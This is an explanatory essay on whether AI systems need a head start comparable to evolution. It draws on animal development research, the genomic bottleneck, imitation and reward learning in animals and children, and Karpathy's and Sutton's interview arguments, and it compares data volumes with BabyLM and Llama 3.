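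Carmichael could see that his embryos lay still, but he couldn't tell whether their nerve cells were firing, which might have been enough to organise the circuits. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested this in zebrafish larvae, which turn and swim to keep up with a pattern moving past them. Raising the fish in the dark made no difference to this response. The researchers then raised other fish in a drug that blocks the electrical impulses nerve cells use to signal. After they washed the drug out, the fish could swim and responded correctly 75 to 90 per cent of the time. For this one behaviour, a working circuit seems to develop before any signal has passed through it.

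The optic tectum, the main visual area of a zebrafish's brain, depends more on use. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reports that its basic pattern of connections forms without input from the eyes, but that visual experience affects the pattern's fine structure.

### Born able and born helpless

The young of precocial species, such as zebras, goats, chickens and ducks, can see and move about soon after birth or hatching. The young of altricial species, such as cats, rats, crows and humans, start out helpless and depend on their parents. The choice of animal matters in this debate because Karpathy's zebra is precocial, whereas Sutton's squirrel is born blind and hairless and spends weeks in a nest before it does anything impressive.

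But it may be better to measure development from conception than from birth. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009), in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans and other mammals*, compared the time from conception to first steps in 24 species. Adult brain mass accounted for 94 per cent of the variation, and a difference in hind-limb anatomy accounted for most of the rest. Human babies start walking about when the model predicts. A foal that walks on its first day has been developing for about a year, compared with about 21 months for a child who walks at twelve months. On this measure, the foal is born at a later stage of a similar programme, so its early walking looks less remarkable.

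The regular timing suggests that growth largely determines when children can start walking, but it doesn't show that they can walk well without practice. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that children between 12 and 19 months old averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. At that rate, they would take about 14,000 steps and fall 100 times in six hours of play. Children with more walking experience went farther and fell less often. This is close to the learning that Sutton describes, but it starts with a body and nervous system that are nearly ready to walk.

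Adolph (2000) distinguishes precocial animals such as chicks and goats, which avoid a cliff without experience, from human infants and other altricial species, which first need a long period of moving about. Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants, of whom 27 left the central board and only three crawled over the deep side, as Rodkey reports in *Eleanor J Gibson* (2010). The infants' apparent early competence may have been learned, since they could already crawl and so had had weeks in which to learn.

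In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) tested infants at a real, adjustable drop, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to go over dangerous edges, but children of the same age who had just started to walk stepped over them repeatedly. A general fear of heights that developed through maturation should not disappear when a child changes posture. In *Fear in Infancy*, LoBue and Adolph (2019) therefore reject the traditional view that fear explains how infants respond to heights. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* proposes instead that infants learn what their own bodies can manage at an edge. They apparently have to learn some of this again for each way of moving.

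However, Adolph's division between precocial and altricial species is too simple. Rats are altricial, but they avoided the cliff the first time they saw it. Oldfield mice are also born helpless, and their burrowing is one of the best examples of an inherited skill. An animal can be helpless at birth because its inherited abilities have not developed yet.

Many of the most flexible learners, including crows, parrots, apes and people, start life dependent on their parents. One explanation is that a brain that does much of its growing outside the womb or egg can adapt to its surroundings while parents keep the animal alive. But large brains also take longer to build, and a mother can carry and feed a fetus for only so long, so helplessness might be a side effect of having a large brain rather than an adaptation for learning. Elephants and dolphins are exceptions, since they learn flexibly but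 can move with their mothers soon after birth. The pattern gives Sutton some support, because the animals people most want to imitate spend a long time learning. The support is weaker than it seems, though, because parents feed and protect these animals while they learn and, in the human case, teach them.

### Experience that is easy to overlook

Raising an animal in the dark removes only its visual experience, and an animal raised in the light may still not get the experience it needs. *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) describes an experiment with ten pairs of kittens that otherwise lived in darkness. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum. A harness and a bar connected it to a small gondola that carried the other kitten the same way whenever the first one moved. Both kittens saw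 much the same things, but only the first changed its view by walking.

After some days of this, the active kittens blinked at approaching objects, stretched out their paws as a surface came near, and stepped off on the shallow side of a visual cliff. The passive kittens did not blink or reach normally and chose between the two sides of the cliff roughly at random. They recovered after two days of running free in a lit room.

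Held and Hein's result supports Sutton's emphasis on action. It is also compatible with Gibson and Walk's, because the dark-raised kittens that came to avoid the cliff had been walking about on it. Kittens seem to need practice in connecting their own movements with changes in what they see. Spelke adds that animals on the cliff relied on optic flow, the way nearby surfaces sweep past faster than distant ones as the viewer moves. Neither pictures of drops nor a record of another animal's journey would teach a kitten how its own movements change what it sees. But the passive kittens recovered in two days, so they must already have had most of what they needed.

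Experience can also begin before birth, or before the senses work. Bursts of activity sweep across the retina of a young mouse while its eyes are still shut. Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that for a short period these waves travel in the pattern the mouse will see when it runs forward. When they disrupted the direction of the waves, cells in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, later responded differently to the direction of motion. The mouse appears to train part of its visual system on artificial data produced by its own retina. It is hard to say whether this is learning or maturation, because neural activity shapes the connections, as in learning, but inherited circuitry generates that activity without input from the outside world. The zebrafish that developed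 without nerve impulses show that not every visual circuit needs such activity to form.

Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, has asked whether a newborn's abilities need much built-in knowledge at all. His group raises chicks from hatching in chambers whose walls are computer screens, so the researchers control nearly everything a chick sees. Chicks that have seen only one object can recognise it from new angles. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built a virtual copy of such a chamber and recorded what an agent moving around in it would see. They used the images to train vision transformers, general-purpose networks of the same family as language models. The networks got no labels and learned by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. After this training, they solved the same recognition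 tasks as the chicks.

This weakens one argument for innate knowledge. If a generic network can get from a chick's first days of sight to a chick's level of recognition, speed alone does not prove that the chick started with special knowledge of objects. But the comparison covers only recognition, not behavior. The researchers had to train a simple classifier on the networks' output to find out what the networks had learned, whereas a chick walks up to the object without instruction. The researchers also chose a learning rule that assumes the world changes smoothly, and an animal would have to inherit something like that rule.

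Another experiment by Wood's group points towards inherited knowledge. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, but when tested, they still searched where the object had disappeared. Like the kittens on the glass, they behaved in a way that fits the ordinary world but contradicts everything they had experienced.

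### From running to reasoning

Karpathy's zebra is a good example of an inherited skill, and he is right that random twitching is a poor description of how an animal starts. The evidence is strongest for abilities that nearly all members of a species have needed for a very long time, such as swimming, digging, judging depth and finding a parent. The ability closest to thought is a chick's expectation that hidden objects stay where they are, but it is still a basic assumption about the physical world. None of these experiments tests whether animals are born able to plan or solve unfamiliar problems.

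Animals do try things out when they meet an unfamiliar problem. Before her visual cliff experiments, Gibson worked with young lambs in a chamber where a light dimmed just before each electric shock. When nothing they did could prevent the shock, the lambs behaved so erratically that the head of the laboratory took it for neurosis. Gibson let another group avoid the shock by lifting a leg when the light dimmed. Spelke recounts that those lambs tried various escape movements and learned the one that worked. Newborn lambs avoid a cliff without any experience of one, but they inherit no response to a dimming light and have to find one by trial and error.

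Reading is an even clearer case, because writing is far too recent for evolution to have equipped us for it. Gibson and her student Anne Pick found that children learn to tell letters apart by discovering the features that distinguish them. In earlier experiments, many other animals had learned to tell objects apart in the same way. Children learning to read are therefore applying an old, inherited way of learning to entirely new material.

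Karpathy's account limits trial and error mainly to motor skills, and the abilities that these experiments show to be inherited are also mostly motor and perceptual. This leaves a gap in his account. If people neither inherit their solutions to problems nor find them by reinforcement, they must get them in some other way, and we cannot identify it from the behaviour of newborns.

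## Is training on text a substitute for evolution?

Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", meaning that it could stand in for the start that evolution gives animals. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he argued that a network with billions of weights needs a rich source of information before it can learn much by trial and error. "We are not going to re-run evolution," he wrote, but we do have a huge number of internet documents, and imitating them gives the network a starting point. He described this as one candidate solution to the cold start problem.

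### Why random starts fail

The cold start problem is that a learner acting at random almost never succeeds, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Suppose an agent must make ten clicks in the right order to book a train ticket, with 20 things it could click each time. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts (20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³). An agent that chooses the right click 80 per cent of the time will succeed about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. This is roughly why computer-using agents can learn today and Karpathy's Universe agents could not.

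Some tasks don't have this problem. When two programs play Go at random, one of them still wins, so AlphaZero had a result to learn from after its first game. Whether a machine needs a head start therefore depends on how often random behaviour earns a reward, which in most useful work is almost never.

Karpathy told Patel that he isn't re-running evolution because he doesn't know how. The scale alone is discouraging. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes evolution as working on countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. If a computer could simulate a whole life in one second, a million computers would need about 32 years to simulate one quadrillion lives. Smaller attempts have had limited success. *Complex computation from developmental priors* reported in 2023 that researchers had not managed to use artificial evolution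 to systematically discover powerful network designs.

But evolution is also wasteful. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas a training program calculates which direction to adjust each weight. The computation needed to repeat what evolution did is therefore a poor guide to how much other methods would need to get a similar result.

### How much information a genome can hold

Patel's doubts about the comparison with evolution began with the size of the genome. The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. There are four possible letters, so each can carry 2 bits, and the whole genome can hold a little under 0.8 gigabytes. Patel said three gigabytes in the interview, probably counting a whole byte for each letter. The smaller figure strengthens his argument that the genome is far too small to describe a brain.

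Zador estimates how many bits a full description of the human brain's wiring would take. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections (synapses), for a total of about 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

| | Bits | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
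| Human genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Language model with 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 180 times |
| List of every synapse in a human brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 times |

Zador's figure is rough. It leaves out the strength of each connection, which would add a few bits per synapse, and it treats every neuron in the brain as an equally likely target. If each neuron could connect only within a neighbourhood of 10,000 cells, specifying each target would take about 13 bits, but the full list of connections would still be about 200,000 times the size of the genome.

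Comparing the genome with a language model needs more caution, because their sizes measure storage capacity rather than how much information they hold. The genome has to build the whole body as well as the brain, and a model's weights contain a good deal of redundancy. The weights are also, as Patel put it, already a brain, while an animal has to grow its brain from instructions. Karpathy agreed that there must be some "miraculous compression" and that the genome must encode learning algorithms that operate after birth.

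Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Small nervous systems don't face it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has ample room to list every synapse. A mammal's genome has to contain wiring rules instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though only in a simple, repeating pattern.

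Zador suspects that the genomic bottleneck is an advantage, because a genome that cannot store every detail has to store wiring rules that work in many situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could have given us a larger one. But this does not show that ours is small because a small genome helps.

### Compressing a skill into a small "genome"

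If the genome contains only general wiring rules, it is hard to see how it could pass on a behavior as specific as the way an oldfield mouse digs an escape tunnel. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, tested whether a small set of numbers could produce a much larger network that works immediately.

They used one network as the brain and a much smaller one as the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength, or weight, of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generated all the large network's weights. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then replaced the large network's weights with that approximation. They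 repeated this cycle, 500 times in the first experiment. They then measured how well the large network performed immediately after the small one had generated its weights.

The first task was recognising handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10 per cent correct and full training gave about 98 per cent. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A small network with 1,973, a 322-fold compression, generated a large network that scored 94 per cent before any training of its own. When the small network had 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, the large network scored 79 per cent. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

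The method also worked for agents that act. In the video game BeamRider, an agent still played its first games excellently when the researchers had compressed its network about 3,500-fold. The closest result in these experiments to Karpathy's zebra came from a simulation called HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged body earns reward for moving forward. With random weights it flailed in one place, but with weights from a "genome" about a fifth the size of its network, it ran in its first episode.

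These results show that a small genome can hold a particular skill as well as general rules, at least for simple tasks. It is still unclear whether the same method could compress a human brain, since 3,500 is far from 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible "genome" in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that is only the minimum needed to tell the neurons apart, and we can infer little from it about how much skill would survive.

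Their "genome" also did not evolve. The researchers adjusted it directly to match what the large network had learned, as if parents could pass on what they had learned through their genes. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that natural selection could have a similar effect by favouring individuals who need to learn less.

On the photographs, networks that started from a "genome" began at a higher level than networks that started at random, but then improved at the same rate. This was the most surprising result, given Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general rules, and it suggests that a network can inherit a skill without inheriting a better ability to learn. When the researchers used the digit "genome" to start a network that had to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, apparently because it had to unlearn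 the digits first.

### Knowledge or a way of learning?

Patel uses that distinction to object that evolution passes on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. If he is right, pretraining cannot substitute for evolution.

The first half of the objection is too strong. An oldfield mouse raised by deer mice knows how to dig an escape tunnel, and a chick that has never seen an animal knows roughly how one moves. This knowledge is narrow, but it is inherited. Patel's objection is more convincing for the abilities people care most about, since no genome contains chess openings or contract law.

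Karpathy answered the second half by saying that pretraining develops general procedures as well as storing facts. A model reduced to those procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core", would have to look facts up, but it would detect when it lacked them.

Karpathy thinks memorised knowledge hinders language models. While writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, he wrote his own routine for synchronising eight processors. The coding models kept suggesting the standard tool instead, because nearly all the code they were trained on used it. He told Patel that people's poor memory is "a feature, not a bug", since it forces them to look for general patterns. This is close to Zador's argument about the genome, although Karpathy was talking about forgetting within a lifetime.

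Karpathy predicted that in 20 years a core with a billion weights could hold a productive conversation. At 16 bits each, those weights would take up 16 billion bits, only about two and a half times the capacity of the human genome. He attributed the size of present models to their training data, saying that a random page from a pretraining set is mostly rubbish and that a network needs a great many weights to compress it all. Patel expected the core to be smaller still, because a recent open model with 20 billion weights already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy doubted that anything interesting could work with much less than a billion, partly because a model must store some knowledge to reason without looking everything up.

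The cognitive core is still a proposal. Karpathy called the two effects of pretraining "unrelated", but he did not describe an experiment that separates them. In many fields they may not be fully separable. For example, much of a doctor's skill at diagnosis is knowing many diseases.

Shuvaev and colleagues found a separation of this kind in a much simpler network. They took the nine-layer network that had learned to sort photographs and reused parts of it to read house numbers. Reusing the first layers sped up learning, while reusing the last two slowed it down. The early layers seem to have held general knowledge about images, and the late ones knowledge specific to the photographs. It is therefore at least possible for training to put general and specific knowledge in different places, though this doesn't show that reasoning and facts occupy different layers of a language model.

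### Searching for a better way to learn

Zador describes animal intelligence as the product of two nested loops. The inner loop is learning, which changes one animal during its life. The outer loop is evolution, which changes the genome over generations according to how many offspring each animal leaves. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he suggests it could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning. Karpathy made the same point six years later.

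How well an animal learns affects how many offspring it leaves, so evolution, the outer loop, favours good learners. Pretraining also rewards some adaptation, which is where in-context learning comes from, because a network that has picked up the subject and style of a document's first page will predict the second page better. But pretraining never measures how well the weights would keep learning once people start using the model.

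Researchers can build an outer loop that does reward good learning. An early version, Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), was close to literal evolution. It represented each learning rule as a graph of mathematical operations and evolved a population of these graphs. In a larger version, published in *Nature*, a DeepMind team that included David Silver let a neural network, called a meta-network, define the rule by which agents learn (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*).

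The meta-network began as a random learning rule because its weights were random. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, used the rule to update themselves. The researchers then estimated how well the agents performed, calculated how to change the meta-network so that agents using it would perform better, and repeated the process many times. Each agent also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance, unlike V(s) in temporal-difference learning, which researchers define as the reward still to come. By the end, the extra predictions carried information about large rewards ahead and about how undecided the agent's own future choices would be.

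The team found its first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and tested it on two collections of games not used in the search. It then added those collections to the search to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games with quite different displays and controls. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks, and that the search produced better rules when it used more varied environments. These results go against a 2021 argument from Google Research that learning rules stored in a neural network do not generalise, because the weights are specific to the domain that produced them.

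DiscoRL fits Patel's description of evolution better than pretraining does. Each generation of agents inherits a way of learning from the last, but no knowledge of a particular game, and no human text is involved. DiscoRL still differs from evolution because the researchers calculated each improvement directly rather than relying on selection, and they chose environments in which agents can be scored.

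Disco103 also leaves the cold start unsolved, because a new agent that uses it inherits a good way of learning from rewards but no skill that would help it find the first reward, whereas a zebra inherits both. So far, pretraining on text is the more useful substitute for inherited skills, and searches like the one that produced Disco103 are the more faithful substitute for an inherited way of learning. Developers could combine the two, but these results don't show how well that would work for a language model.

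### Learning once and copying the result

Sutton has a different answer to the claim that machines need a replacement for evolution. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas developers could copy what one digital agent had learned into the next. He called this a huge saving and thought it would matter much more than trying to learn from people.

Copying makes slow learning practical. If one agent needed 30 years of experience to become useful, and developers then made a million copies, that would average about 16 minutes of experience per copy. An animal cannot pass on its learning this way, because almost nothing it learns gets into its genome. Evolution has to give each newborn a good start partly because each newborn has so little time to learn. A machine that needed to learn only once could start out much less capable than a newborn zebra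 and still become useful.

But copying doesn't help the first agent learn. Copying a Universe agent that had earned no reward after a year of clicking would have been useless, and a million agents clicking at random would still have needed about ten million attempts each to book one ticket in the earlier example. Sutton's reply therefore works only where a beginner can make at least slow progress.

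Copying is not an advantage over language models either, since developers already pretrain a model once and copy it for everyone who uses it. In the interview, Patel agreed that copying would be necessary, but said this was true whether or not developers started from a language model.

A full copy may also carry over too much. HalfCheetah agents trained from random weights often found odd ways to earn their reward, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 per cent stronger and compared agents that started with a complete copy of such a network against agents generated from the compressed "genome". Both did badly at first, but the second group adapted much faster because it had inherited an ordinary running gait and had no bad habits to unlearn. The experiment used one simulated body and only about fivefold compression, but it is the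 study's best support for Zador's view that limiting the information passed between generations can be useful. Sutton sees a related danger in merging what different copies have learned. He told Patel that you could "lose your mind" by taking in knowledge from outside.

### What newborn animals imply for machines

The evidence from newborns supports Karpathy's case against starting from nothing, so animals are not a precedent for a machine that learns everything from its own experience.

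The head start need not be human text, since no animal gets its start that way. Text also supplies almost the opposite of what newborn animals have. A foal can balance, judge depth and follow its mother but knows no facts, while a language model has read a lot about horses but has no experience of moving a body. Pretraining replaces evolution in that it comes first and makes later learning possible, but it supplies different abilities. This suggests that text should be a good start for work that people do largely through language, and a much weaker one for controlling a body.

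Developers can also give a network a head start in other ways. They can build it into the design, as they did with convolutional networks, which detect the same features everywhere in an image and were partly inspired by the visual cortex. They can also use a learning rule found by search, or train an agent in simulation first. Karpathy favors text because it is available in enormous quantities and has already worked on a wide range of tasks. That is a good practical argument, though a better method could overturn it.

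Like Karpathy, Zador compared AI to planes and birds, but he drew the opposite conclusion. A plane flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish, so he argued that a machine would need the same design principles as a brain to do what people do. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since become very good at many language and reasoning tasks, after a head start from text that is unlike any animal's, so his prediction looks wrong for those abilities. His other examples were building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher. His argument is harder to dismiss for these, because documents contain very little about what a body has to do to manage any of them.

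## Do animals and children learn by imitation, and from how much data?

If people neither inherit their solutions to problems nor find them by reinforcement, they may copy them from each other. Language models would then have a precedent in nature, since pretraining is imitation on an enormous scale. But when Patel suggested that children learn first by imitation, Sutton answered "No, of course not" and asked about their first six months. He sees babies waving their hands, moving their eyes and making sounds, and nobody gives them a target for any of these movements. Patel brought up school, and Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and that squirrels learn all about the world without it.

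### What a demonstration leaves out

Sutton and Karpathy agree that an animal can watch a demonstration but nobody moves its limbs for it. A girl who watches her father throw a ball sees his arm move but not which muscles he tenses or when, and his timing would be wrong for her shorter arm. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. According to the review *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, an imitator has to turn what it sees or hears into a matching sequence of movements, and researchers still disagree about how it does this.

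A language model has no correspondence problem, because it reads and writes the same tokens. Robots do have this problem, and engineers often avoid it by steering the robot through a task themselves, so that the recording contains the correct motor commands.

Sutton could therefore be right that animals never receive the correct action and still underestimate how much they learn from watching.

### Do newborns imitate?

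If babies could imitate from birth, evolution would already have solved the correspondence problem for them. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that they can. At the time, most psychologists agreed with Jean Piaget that infants could not copy a facial gesture until they were 8 to 12 months old, because they cannot see their own faces.

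In the first of two experiments, an adult showed six babies, aged 12 to 17 days, four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers one after another. Students watched recordings of the babies without knowing which gesture each baby had seen. They judged each gesture most likely when the adult had just made it. In the second experiment, 12 slightly older babies sucked a pacifier while they watched, so they could respond only after the adult had stopped. They stuck out their tongues more often after seeing the adult do it than after seeing the adult open their mouth. The researchers didn't tell the parents the purpose of the study, because parents who knew it had practised the gestures at home.

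The largest attempt to repeat the finding failed. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, showed 106 infants nine gestures and sounds and two moving objects, such as a spoon poking through a tube, at one, three, six and nine weeks. The infants stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face as when they saw someone stick out a tongue. If the researchers had used only the open mouth for comparison, as in the second experiment of 1977, they would have found apparent imitation at one and nine weeks, but with only the happy face they would have found none at any age.

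Thirteen researchers, including Meltzoff, replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* that the 2016 study had 11 design flaws and that its own data showed infants imitating tongue protrusion. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues then reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019) that 42 babies no more than three days old copied tongue, head and finger movements.

Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But the results varied widely, and none of the 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had blamed explained the variation. The institution that ran a study did predict its result, and six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Imprecise studies also tended to report larger effects,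 as would happen if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. Several members of the team had worked on the 2016 study, but they accept that the successful groups may be doing something right that nobody has identified.

This is too weak to show that people are born imitators. Heyes (2016) concluded in *Imitation* that people learn to imitate, and Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that the ability appears at around six to eight months. Sutton's question about the first six months was a good one, but it has little bearing on the following years, when children do most of the learning that Patel had in mind.

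### How a bird copies a song

Songbirds can learn to imitate a song without being given the correct movements. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually its father. Its first attempts sound like babbling, but over several weeks of practice they come to resemble the song it remembers. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported an experiment in which he deafened white-crowned sparrows after they had heard an adult sing but before they began to practise. They grew up to sing abnormal songs, which showed that they needed to hear their own attempts as well as remember the adult's song.

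In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues at Cornell University recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches. The researchers randomly played a sound that made one syllable seem wrong to the bird. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. This looks like the error signal in temporal-difference learning, with closeness to the intended song as the reward.

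The adult bird therefore provides the goal, and the young bird discovers the movements by trial and error. Sutton similarly told Patel that babies may want to make the same sounds as their parents but have no examples of the actions needed. On this account, imitation and reinforcement learning are compatible, and a learner without a sound to copy would not know what to practise.

### Copying a sequence of actions

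In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then put the stick through an opening at the front to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the top hole led nowhere, they mostly skipped the first step. The children copied both steps in either case. According to Davis and colleagues, this reflects a general difference in that other great apes tend to reproduce the result of an action, whereas children reproduce the action itself.

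The children's behaviour weakens the point that Karpathy grants Sutton. A four-year-old can already push a stick into a hole. Watching an adult do it doesn't give her the muscle commands, but it shows her which of her existing actions to perform, and in what order. That is close to a supervised example. The same is true of speech once a child can pronounce words. Sutton could answer that the child copies to please the adult, which would make approval the reward, but she would still learn what to do from the adult's actions.

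Social learning can also help an animal past the cold start problem. In an experiment that Alice Bridges and colleagues reported in 2024, bumblebees had to push a blue tab out of the way before they could push a red one and reach the sugar water in a puzzle box. Bees with no demonstrator failed to open the box, even with up to 24 days of access. The researchers couldn't train demonstrators until they temporarily added a reward after the first step. But five of 15 inexperienced bees that foraged with a trained demonstrator learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

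The bees left to themselves, like Karpathy's Universe agents, faced a reward too many steps away to find by chance. The successful bees could have succeeded without copying any movements. Following another bee to the blue tab may have drawn their attention to it, and ordinary learning could explain the rest. This is very different from supervised learning, but it shows that even an insect can learn from others what it would probably not have discovered alone.

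### Is culture a thin layer?

Patel raised with Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument about why people depend on imitation. Nobody living in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, bait and kill a seal and prepare the meat safely. A group develops a working method over many generations, and each child has to learn it by imitating elders, perhaps making small changes.

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* describes a case where relying on one's own experience would be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains chemicals that release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who learned only from the results she noticed would drop the other steps. The remaining cyanide could harm her family over years. Copying every step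 is sensible when people can't tell what each one is for, which may be why the children with the transparent box did so.

Sutton said he thought about this "the same way", but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning" and learning to predict. He added that people were animals before they had language.

The layer that imitation adds could require little extra machinery, since it relies on perception, memory and control of the body, which other animals also have, but its effects are large. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. They did roughly twice as well on social problems, and by far the largest gap was in learning a solution from a demonstration. Children of that age have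 had little schooling, so it is hard to attribute their advantage to modern education.

Henrich's argument supports learning from other people as a starting point, but not as the only way to learn. Somebody had to discover how to hunt seals before anyone could copy it, and a group in which everyone only copied would never improve its methods.

### Do people use reinforcement learning to think?

Karpathy told Patel that people hardly use reinforcement learning to solve problems, and he contrasted them with language models trained that way. A model makes hundreds of attempts at a math problem, and training strengthens every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the wrong turns. He argued that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would think about which parts had gone well.

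This objection applies to one crude form of reinforcement learning, in which a single final result counts equally for every step. Karpathy was more sympathetic to reinforcement learning in his appendix to *Animals vs Ghosts*. He compared human learning to a model that reads a problem with a worked example, attempts the problem and gets a reward if the answer is correct, and he called this reinforcement learning.

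The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague brought together recordings from monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. A temporal-difference error behaves the same way. It is positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when an expected reward arrives and negative when an expected reward doesn't. Later experiments showed that dopamine contributes to the learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue that they would normally have ignored.

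These are simple associations, much simpler than proving a theorem. Experiments suggest that people combine reward learning with other processes. In 2012 Anne Collins and Michael Frank asked people to learn by trial and error which button went with each of several pictures. People learned quickly when there were only two or three pictures and more slowly when there were six, which a standard reinforcement learning model doesn't predict. They seemed to be holding the answers in working memory. This supports Karpathy, because much of the learning wasn't reinforcement learning even though the task was designed to measure it. On the other hand, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found in 2011 that people making choices in two stages both planned ahead and repeated choices that had recently been rewarded. Activity in the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals, reflected both.

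Karpathy's claim that, "roughly speaking", people don't use reinforcement learning is too broad, because reward affects choices that involve some planning. His narrower claim about difficult reasoning may be correct, but nobody has measured how much of a mathematician's skill comes from rewarded attempts.

### How much language does a child need?

Even if children learn partly by copying, they need far less material than a language model. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. At the BabyLM rate, a child would need nearly 1.5 million years to encounter that many.

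| Learner | Words | Compared with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on one child's video | about 250,000 | 1/400 |
| Child of about 13 | up to 100 million | 1 |
| BabyLM entry, larger track | up to 100 million | 1 |
| Llama 3 | about 11 trillion | about 110,000 |

The comparison with Llama 3 is slightly unfair, because no 13-year-old knows contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. BabyLM is a better test because it fixes the amount of text. The organisers reported that the winning entries in the first round, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding, so the results don't show that the small models could hold a conversation or write software. But learning English grammar evidently doesn't require trillions of words, even for a network with no inherited knowledge of language.

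Small models can also make up for a lack of text with extra computation. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and the winner combined two ways of predicting missing words. Entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, whereas a child doesn't hear the same years of speech over and over. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text.

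Children also take in much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, that comes to about 115 terabytes, roughly twice the size of Llama 3's training text. Most of it is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so vision can't be the main reason that children learn language from so few words. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

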